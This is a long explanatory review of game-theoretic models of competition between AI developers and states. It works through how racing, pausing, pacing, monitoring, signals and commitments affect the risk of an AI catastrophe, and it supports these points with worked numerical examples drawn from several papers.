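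Decisiveness is hard to measure. The paper's example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily on the project. The paper interprets this as a response to rising decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised enmity, so the example can't separate the effects of decisiveness and enmity.

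### When the laggard takes the greater risk

In the original model, the danger is greatest when the teams are evenly matched. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this can change if states can wait for a technology to become safer. In their model, each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level at the end of each period. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e.

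If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of eventually losing, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is enmity. If one state instead deploys the weaker version, the race ends with probability q, which includes a probability d of disaster. Deploying is better than waiting if qe/2 > d. If the risk of disaster is 1% and enmity is 0.5, a state will deploy even when the weaker version has only a 5% chance of ending the race.

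A laggard at level 1 has no weaker version available, so it has to accept a higher risk, 11% in one of the paper's examples, to get the same chance of ending the race. If enmity is moderate or its technology isn't very effective, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and its technology works fairly well, it gambles, and the danger falls if it catches up, because it can then compete with the safer version. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for the reckless laggard, as participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind.

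Safety research can also backfire in the model. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% neither state uses its most powerful version until it is perfectly safe. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A developer that publishes a safety technique and expects its rivals' plans to stay the same could miss this effect. Stafford and colleagues find that the effect matters less when enmity is high, because the states may already be deploying their most dangerous versions.

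Riskier deployment by one state puts pressure on the other to take more risk too, partly because winning quickly prevents the rival from causing a disaster. Sometimes each state will hold back only if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game. The paper reports the safest equilibrium in such cases, so its risk estimates are optimistic there. It also holds the speed of learning fixed, so neither state can catch up by spending more or fall behind by slowing its research.

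### Strategies that spread by imitation

The Anh Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). Developers in their model copy strategies that have done well for others instead of calculating a best reply. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

Suppose the race is short, only the final prize matters, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast but lose everything with probability r. If both developers are safe, each expects half the prize. If both are unsafe, each expects half of 1.5(1 − r) times the prize, because the prize also arrives sooner. Joint safety is therefore better when r is above 33%. But a safe developer always loses the race to an unsafe one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, being safe earns more on average only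 when r is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behavior spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

Conditional safety is little help in a short race, because a developer that falls behind in the first round has no time to recover. It does better in a long race where the profits along the way matter more than the final prize, since the developer gives up an advantage only once. The timing of the race's end also matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a related game in which an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps instead of 1, and the company furthest ahead at the end takes the prize. After each round from the fifth onward, the race has a 20% chance of ending. A conditionally safe company can draw level by answering a single breach in the next round, but if the breach comes in round five or later, there is a 20% chance that the race ends before it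 can respond.

The developers in these models follow fixed rules, even when those rules respond to what a rival does. A conditionally safe developer copies its rival whether or not that is in its interest, so caution is a complement by assumption. The models can show whether such a rule would survive competition, but not whether an AI company would follow it.

### More and smaller competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes.

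When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth −5 to the firm that builds it and −8 to every other firm. Each firm would prefer that nobody built it, but if somebody is going to, each would rather build it itself. An executive can therefore consistently ask for regulation while racing. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but below the critical number of firms it can also make AGI safer.

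Safety choices are complements here too. If one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the authors work. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives a reason why choices might sometimes be substitutes instead: firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. A rival that deploys early could make waiting more attractive.

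The result about fragmentation also depends on the assumption that total resources are fixed. If a new AI company brings in money that investors would not have given to its competitors, total resources grow, and the effect on safety could be different.

### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

In May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues used a similar model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a country would do best to stop developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Each of two countries either pauses, with safety s = 1, or races, with s = 0.85. The 15% risk from racing is a rough figure based on surveys of experts.

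If both countries choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same contest function, with 1/m in place of σ. Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^B, where the race boost B is (1 − s)/σ. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing raises an evenly matched country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

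A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. W, the winner's advantage, plays the role of enmity. The important change from the original model is that C can be any size, so a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. Let L be a country's chance of losing when both choose the same policy. If its rival pauses, the country does best to pause too when

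C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, the country does best to pause anyway when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

For evenly matched countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9, far apart because pausing achieves much less when the rival races. If the rival pauses, pausing too reduces the risk of catastrophe from 12% to zero. If the rival races, pausing reduces the risk only from 15% to 12%, and the country's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. Pauses are therefore complements. They would stop being complements only if winning depended so much on chance that both countries would pause anyway.

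The paper names four "worlds" after their stable outcomes. For W = 1 and σ = 0.1, its formulas put them at these values of C:

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

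A frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 has an 88% chance of winning if both countries pause, so it has little reason to race. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses. A frontrunner that assumed the laggard would copy its pause would be wrong if C were 3 but right if C were 4.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas complicate their claim that Preemption dominates when the countries are nearly level. A race is the only stable outcome over a wider range of C when the frontrunner has a modest lead than when the countries are level. The range of C in which a race is possible is widest when the countries are level, reaching 8.9, but for most of that range a mutual pause is also stable if each country trusts the other to keep it.

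The thresholds fall when winning matters less or the race is less predictable. For evenly matched countries, lowering W to 0.7 reduces them to 0.8 and 5.9, and doubling σ to 0.2 reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. In the formulas, σ measures how much luck affects which country wins. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formulas assume that one country always wins.

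This also means that a "pause" in the model still ends with someone building superintelligence, with no risk. That assumption may make restraint look better than it is. If pausing left a 5% risk and gave up correspondingly less speed, the first threshold for level countries would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. The countries also choose only once, so neither can pause for a while and resume if the other cheats.

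Whether a moratorium is in a country's interest depends mainly on C, which is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be, and governments act on what they believe C to be. As evidence that perceived C is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from researchers, government AI safety institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity. These show that concern has spread, but not whether the US or Chinese government would put C at 1.6 or at 9.

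## Models in which developers choose how fast to go

The countries in Roussel and colleagues' model choose once, either to pause or to race. A real developer can also go at half speed, or pause for a few months and start again when a rival gains on it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released in September 2026, models two firms that have these options.

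### Racing and pacing

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate per year at which a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far that firm is above the threshold.

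A firm's profits are proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A year at full speed therefore raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same speed.

The paper compares two ways of playing this game. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader plays its best response to that. When the firms are level, they race below the threshold, move at speed g once they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

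Suppose both firms are level and on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and there is no danger. If they race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. With a discount rate of r, the two options are worth these multiples of a year's current profit:

pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

The effective hazard λ is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the real, changing hazard does. Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), that is, when the danger avoided is at least as large as the growth given up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, pacing is at least as good for the firms once λ reaches 0.02, or about a 2% chance of disaster a year.

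This condition compares two outcomes. Whether firms will actually pace depends on what each would do given the other's strategy:

| Effective hazard | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the point at which pacing together becomes better than racing together. A firm that races from a tie stays in front, so it gets at least the value of racing together whatever its rival does. If that value is higher than the value of pacing together, a firm will start racing.

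The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a leader gives up by pacing while its rival races, because the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profits. The hazard must exceed this cutoff for the leader to pace against a rival that always races.

The range between the two cutoffs can be wide. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.46, most of a firm's gain comes at its rival's expense. The lower cutoff is still 2%, but the upper one is 25%. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 10%, pacing together is worth 12.5 years of current profit and racing together only 6.25. Racing is still an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress favors pacing. In this example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cutoffs.

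They also work through a case in the middle range, in which a leader starts on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. Racing from the start is worth 0.345 times the leader's initial profits. Slowing down until the rival catches up, then racing again because the rival won't pace, is worth 0.340. By the same formulas, slowing down is worth 0.370 if the rival paces once it is level. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will pace. It can't judge this from the rival's first reaction, because the rival races to catch up in both cases.

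### Pausing alone

The equilibria above depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that respond to the whole history of play and find that a firm can protect itself by pausing alone.

Suppose the firms are level on the threshold and one pauses. The other alone then decides how far the frontier goes beyond the threshold. A disaster would end its own profits, so it has a selfish reason to wait for safety. Waiting also protects the firm that paused, which can therefore count on more than it would get from a race. At an earlier tie, its rival can use the same reasoning to pause first and rely on the other firm's caution. Repeating the argument raises the minimum that each firm can expect, which rules out any equilibrium that gives the firms less. This limits the probability of disaster by any given date, provided that g is above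 one half and the discount rate is above α.

The argument holds even if the rival makes no promises and has no goodwill. But it depends on the rival knowing how dangerous the technology is, and the rival will be only as careful as its own profits justify. Cooperation in this model can also be unsafe, because for some parameter values both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

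### What rivals cannot see

When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their models until deployment, a firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of L(1 − g), where L is the lag before its rival can see the new model. It keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too.

The longest lag that still allows pacing increases with the danger of the race. With α at 0.5, β at 0.46, g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%, the paper's formula gives about 6 months when the hazard is a constant 3% a year, 18 months when it is 5%, and almost 4 years when it is 10%. Below 2%, no lag is short enough to allow pacing, and above 25%, any lag allows it. So secrecy does the most harm when the hazard is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

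The formula assumes that an AI model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. If accidents can happen during internal use, a firm that races in secret also exposes its rival to danger without warning.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in a company could shorten the lag. Evaluators at Anthropic could help competitors check whether Anthropic is pacing, but they don't show Anthropic what its competitors are doing.

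Restraint can be hard to see too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. Past a certain level of capability, a firm whose rival had stopped would want to stop as well. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither goes past that level, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If firms take too long to notice, the one that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, and racing forever can become an equilibrium.

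In the paper's numerical example, the average detection delay is too long only if it exceeds 15 years. But the hazard in that example is 1 per year, which gives a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing. If racing were less dangerous, detection would have to be faster.

Faster detection can also backfire when a firm suspects that its rival may never stop. If proof arrives quickly, a firm loses little by racing until it arrives, so each is tempted to wait for the other. Suppose each thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. In the same example, both can stop at an agreed date if detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, and one can stop first if it takes less than about 7 months. Neither plan works for delays in between. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy a fragile agreement to stop together, although a large one would replace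 it with a sturdier arrangement in which one firm stops first.

### A prize for coming first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, examines how much labs would slow down under a rule that bound them all. It models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps to that share throughout. A larger share gets the lab to the end of this period sooner but leaves less time to build up safety knowledge.

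Each lab has three reasons to hurry. It would rather have its payoff sooner. It ignores the losses that a catastrophe would impose on the other labs. It is also more likely to win a commercial prize if it finishes early. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of winning the prize over a rival by 2.5.

Gan measures these pressures by how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, ignoring other labs' losses adds 0.5, and the prize adds 7.5, for a total of about 8.3. Under a shared rule, the required reduction is 0.25 points, because the rule takes everyone's losses into account and delays everyone equally, which leaves the odds of winning unchanged.

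In the baseline, racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they spend 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance. A rule that could delay them by at most 12 months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

The 18 months and the 75% are targets from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly half. The 69 months and the 6% follow from those targets and further assumptions about computing power and safety research. If racing instead carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%. If racing carried less than about a 12% chance, labs' impatience and disregard for one another's losses would push them beyond the assumed 50% even without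 a prize.

In the model, labs go faster when research is made safer. If every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise the share they use for capability research to 75%, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4.1% under a common rule with the same share for safety. For this reason, Gan expects the race to continue under the White House Accord, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit.

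### When only one lab slows down

Gan then holds one lab at a lower share and works out what the other two would do:

| Restrained lab's share | Each rival's share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one lab almost stops, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

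Most of that reduction comes directly from the restrained lab, because each lab in this model is a separate source of danger and contributes a third of the total hazard. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%, which accounts for 14 of the 18 points. The other 4 come from the rivals' response. A lab that treated its rivals as fixed would make a fairly small mistake here.

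The rivals respond so little because the danger from one lab doesn't affect another lab's best speed. That danger reduces the other lab's expected gains by the same proportion whether it goes fast or slow. The labs' choices affect each other only through the contest for the prize, which has two opposing effects. When one lab drops back, the contest between the others becomes more even, so a head start improves their odds by more. But each of them is also more likely to win, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe.

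Which effect is stronger depends on the prize and the stake (what a lab keeps if it survives without winning). At the baseline the two effects cancel, so the other labs don't respond to a small slowdown. Gan's formula implies that if the prize were smaller than the stake, the other two labs would speed up even if one left the race entirely.

Publication can change this. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Gan shows that they would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep much of their work private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign competitors.

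### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion in a model that first appeared in December 2025. Two countries are close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth V. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each country loses D.

Suppose π is 0.5, V is 60, I is 10 and D is 100. A country that deploys first can expect 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10, which is −30. If it lets the other country deploy, it can expect −50. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs become −80 and −100, and deploying is still better by 20. The size of the disaster does not affect the choice because a disaster is equally likely, and equally bad, whoever deploys.

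Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which countries deploy at an expected loss. In this example, it runs from 20 to 120. Doubling D raises the upper end to 220, so the range grows with the danger. If each country also thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger disaster makes each country more eager to deploy first.

All of this assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. Tan acknowledges that the model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, since the race is already under way. But if neither country deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −30. Assuming that a country always deploys first if it chooses to deploy, it should wait when the chance that its rival will also wait is above 40%. When D is 200, that threshold falls to 20%.

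The size of the disaster therefore matters whenever a country is unsure what its rival will do. This weakens Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race. A warning shot might do little if both countries were certain to deploy, but otherwise it could make each willing to wait with less confidence that the other will wait too.

Tan identifies one situation in which a country can wait to deploy, which is when it can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. As the rival gets closer, the pressure to deploy returns, and a country that is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits. In the example, promising the loser about 45% of the value would keep both countries from deploying until the expected benefits justified the danger to both.

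### Why the models disagree

The three models give different answers about how one developer's slowdown changes the other's best speed:

| Model | The rival's best response |
|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Race if the hazard is low. If it is high, catch up and then pace. In between, either can be best, depending on what the firms expect of each other. |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Slow down, carry on or speed up, depending on the size of the prize and of the slowdown. |
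| Tan | Deploy first, unless the slowdown leaves the other side verifiably unable to deploy. |

The models disagree most sharply about how danger affects developers' choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard makes firms more willing to pace, while in Tan's model a worse disaster does not. The disaster hurts everyone equally in both models, but they differ in whether a developer can reduce the danger by slowing down.

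In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader controls the frontier until its rival catches up, so slowing down gives it a period of safety even if the rival never slows. In Tan's model, a country that waits gets no safety, because its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. A developer with a year's lead is in something like the leader's position in the first model. If its lead shrinks until a rival could deploy tomorrow, its position becomes more like that of the country in Tan's model, so a slowdown would be most useful early.

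When one of two firms pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the other takes sole control of the danger, which gives it a reason to be careful, but when one of Gan's labs slows down, the others are exactly as dangerous as before. Gan's labs also can't change their shares partway through, so none of them can wait to see whether a rival slows down and then do the same.

### When the follower learns from the leader

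These models leave out spillover, except in Gan's case of complete publication. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds it to a race between two countries. Each month, the follower advances through its own research and closes a fixed fraction of the gap by learning from the leader.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it takes longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. When each country's own research runs at a steady speed, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is

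(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u,

where u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the two are equal, a six-month lead lasts a little over eight months. If learning contributes about four times as much, it lasts about a year.

Gan's baseline has a six-month lead that takes a year to close, which implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. The one-year figure is an assumption, again taken from the AI Futures Project, so the 81% is not evidence of how much any real country copies.

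With these inputs, a 12-month pause by the leader alone would cut the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a pause by both countries would cut it to 27%. These results support acting alone, but they depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes. If the follower's program stayed dangerous until it finished too, even a 24-month pause by both would leave the chance at 79%.

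A pause of more than a year requires both countries to take part, since the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for that long. The pause also becomes harder to police over time, because both countries keep adding computing power and a follower that cheated could catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

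With the payoffs in Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it. But the monitoring this requires becomes more expensive as the time to respond shrinks, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to about 32 months. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

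## How signals and commitments can change a rival's choice

In several of these models, a developer should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. In the RAND study's assurance game, where the shared cost is 4, it must believe that its rival is more likely than not to hold back. A developer that wants its rival to hold back therefore has to change what the rival expects. It can send a signal, which is evidence of what it already wants to do, or make a commitment, which changes what it will want to do later.

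### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

The same act can have opposite effects on different rivals. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) contrasts two models of how states blunder into war, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes the steps in each. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival that is mostly afraid of it. The rival becomes more aggressive, the state decides its first threat was too mild, and two sides with minor differences can end up fighting. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to a rival that wants to expand. The rival concludes that threats work, demands more, and ignores the state's later warnings even though the state now means them.

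Jervis thinks that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants. He cites Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, who argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, America would need the weapons, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted money. This reasoning treats Soviet intentions as fixed, but if the spiral model is right, the buildup could make a peaceful rival hostile.

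Jervis believes states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. One reason is that cooperation is often less dramatic than threats. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression. An AI developer that shows restraint by not training a model has the same problem. But Jervis also warns against seeing a spiral in every worsening relationship. The United States and Japan grew more hostile through the 1930s because their aims really did conflict.

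The MIT notes list conditions that make concessions more dangerous, one of which is that the rival can use what it gains to take more. A lead in AI may meet this condition, because a developer can use its models to speed up its own research. Letting a rival catch up could therefore be a riskier concession than warning it about an accident.

When a state can't tell which kind of rival it faces, Jervis advises it to combine firmness with reassurance, choosing policies that won't fail disastrously if it guesses wrong. He admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

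### What a concession can prove

Suppose lab B thinks there is a 40% chance that lab A is trustworthy, meaning that A would rather hold back together than race alone. Lab A then delays a finished model by three months. B thinks that a trustworthy lab would do this 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time, perhaps to look good. By Bayes' rule, B's new belief that A is trustworthy is

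(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

If trustworthy labs go on to hold back, B's confidence that A will hold back is now above one half, so B should hold back too in the assurance game. The table compares this delay with other things A might do. All the percentages are invented.

| Lab A's gesture | Chance a trustworthy lab makes it | Chance an untrustworthy lab makes it | B's belief if A makes it | B's belief if A doesn't |
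|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement in favor of safety | 95% | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| A three-month delay | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| The same delay, when the model may not be ready | 80% | 60% | 47% | 25% |
| A two-year halt | 2% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

Both kinds of lab make the statement because it requires no sacrifice, so B learns nothing from it. The two-year halt would show B which kind of lab it faces, but even a trustworthy lab almost never dares to try it, so B learns almost nothing from its absence. B learns from the delay only if it can rule out selfish reasons for it. If the model might not have been ready anyway, B's belief that the lab is trustworthy stays below one half.

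Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, explains why the two kinds of actor might behave differently. His central result is that trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model with these payoffs:

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
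|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy side cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Trustworthy side defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Untrustworthy side cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Untrustworthy side defects** | 2 | 0 |

Each side knows its own type but not the other's. They play twice, and α multiplies the first-round payoffs to set how much is at stake in that round. Suppose each side starts with a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, α is 1, and everyone expects only trustworthy sides to cooperate in the first round.

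A trustworthy side that cooperates expects 0 in the first round and 2/3 in the second, when it can cooperate with a trustworthy partner. If it defects, it expects 1/3 in the first round and nothing in the second, because its partner will take it for untrustworthy. An untrustworthy side expects 2/3 if it defects at once. If it cooperates to fool its partner, it expects to lose 1/3 in the first round and gain 2/3 in the second, for a total of 1/3. So trustworthy sides cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy sides defect, which means that cooperating proves a side is trustworthy.

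If α were below 2/3, an untrustworthy side would gain by cooperating as a trick. If α were above 2, a trustworthy side would find cooperating too risky. More generally, with these payoffs, α has to be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t), where t is the initial chance that a side is trustworthy and is less than one half. Some value of α always works, which is why Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. But the range narrows quickly as t falls. When t is 10%, α has to be between 0.2 and 0.25, and a real government would struggle to size a concession that precisely.

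Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play the game for money. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most often at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts. But when initial trust was low, these pairs still failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at those stakes.

Kydd's result also assumes that both types lose equally when a rival exploits them. That may not be true of AI developers, because a lab that worries about catastrophe may fear a reckless competitor's victory more than a cynical lab does. If a trustworthy side lost 3 instead of 1 when exploited, then at a trust level of one third it would refuse to cooperate whenever α was above 0.4. An untrustworthy side would imitate any gesture smaller than 2/3, so no gesture could separate the two types.

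### Building trust in small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that the United States make a series of small concessions to the Soviet Union without waiting for a treaty. He called the plan GRIT, for Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction. As the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes it, each step should be small and reversible enough to leave American security intact, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the Soviets responded with a comparable step, the United States would take a bigger one, and if they didn't, it could reverse course without losing much. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 is the usual example.

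Under Osgood's ground rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a government should announce each step in public beforehand, describe it as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite the other side to reciprocate. It should spread its steps across different fields, such as science, trade and law as well as weapons, and keep going for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond at first. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay on the same strategy, stresses that the side taking a step can only invite reciprocity, not insist on it, and that no step should be so large that the other side can't reciprocate.

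GRIT seems to conflict with Kydd's model, because an untrustworthy side may also be willing to take a step that doesn't endanger its security. A series of steps can partly solve this. If a trustworthy lab is 1.5 times as likely as an untrustworthy one to take each of four steps, the four together raise a rival's belief that the lab is trustworthy from 40% to 77%. But this calculation assumes that each step is independent evidence. A lab that delayed one model to cover up a technical problem might delay three more for the same reason. Osgood's rule about variety helps, because a single hidden motive is less likely to explain a delayed release, a published safety method and an invitation to inspectors.

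In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes another benefit of small steps. Two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat, so neither wants to go first. If they divide the money into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and each can see that cheating would end a valuable arrangement. AI development is harder to divide up. If a single training run could decide the race, a developer might cooperate on everything else and still cheat on that run.

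### Binding yourself

Signals don't help two rivals who really are in a prisoner's dilemma, because honest signals would only confirm that each would race. The rivals need a commitment that changes the incentives of at least one of them.

Schelling illustrates commitment with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. He would now rather walk away than pay a dollar over $16,000, so the seller's best reply is to accept that price. The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer can't get out of it. It could also fail if the seller paid the third party a small sum to cancel it.

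Commitments can also backfire when both sides make them. If the buyer and seller each commit before hearing from the other, they may lose a sale that both wanted. Schelling notes that governments often commit themselves by stirring up public opinion against concessions. Two governments that both promised voters never to slow down first could trap themselves in an AI race that neither wanted.

Different commitments work in different games. The next table shows how a rival would respond to each kind under the RAND payoffs, if it believed the commitment and expected its own choice to be noticed at once. The last row assumes a penalty that lowers the rival's payoff by 2, such as a loss of chip exports.

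| Commitment | Rival's best reply when the shared cost is 1 | Rival's best reply when the shared cost is 4 | What has to be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back whatever the rival does | Accelerate (7 against 6) | Hold back (6 against 4) | The committed side's pace |
| Hold back only if the rival does | Hold back (6 against 5) | Hold back (6 against 2) | Both sides' pace |
| Hold back, but penalize a rival that accelerates | Hold back (6 against 5) | Hold back (6 against 2) | Both sides' pace, and the readiness to impose the penalty |

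Committing to unconditional restraint is enough to get a rival to hold back in the assurance game, where the rival only needs to know that the other side won't race. This commitment requires the least monitoring, since the side making it doesn't have to watch its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the rival can exploit the commitment by racing.

A conditional commitment to hold back only if the rival does works in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise to hold back is hard to make credible, because once the rival has held back, accelerating is worth 7 instead of 6. The threat to race after a breach is already credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But as with the grim trigger, the committed side has to notice a breach in time.

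Threats are harder to believe when carrying them out would hurt the side that made them. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* places the dividing line roughly at the national border. A country has to persuade others that it would fight abroad, but not that it would defend its homeland.

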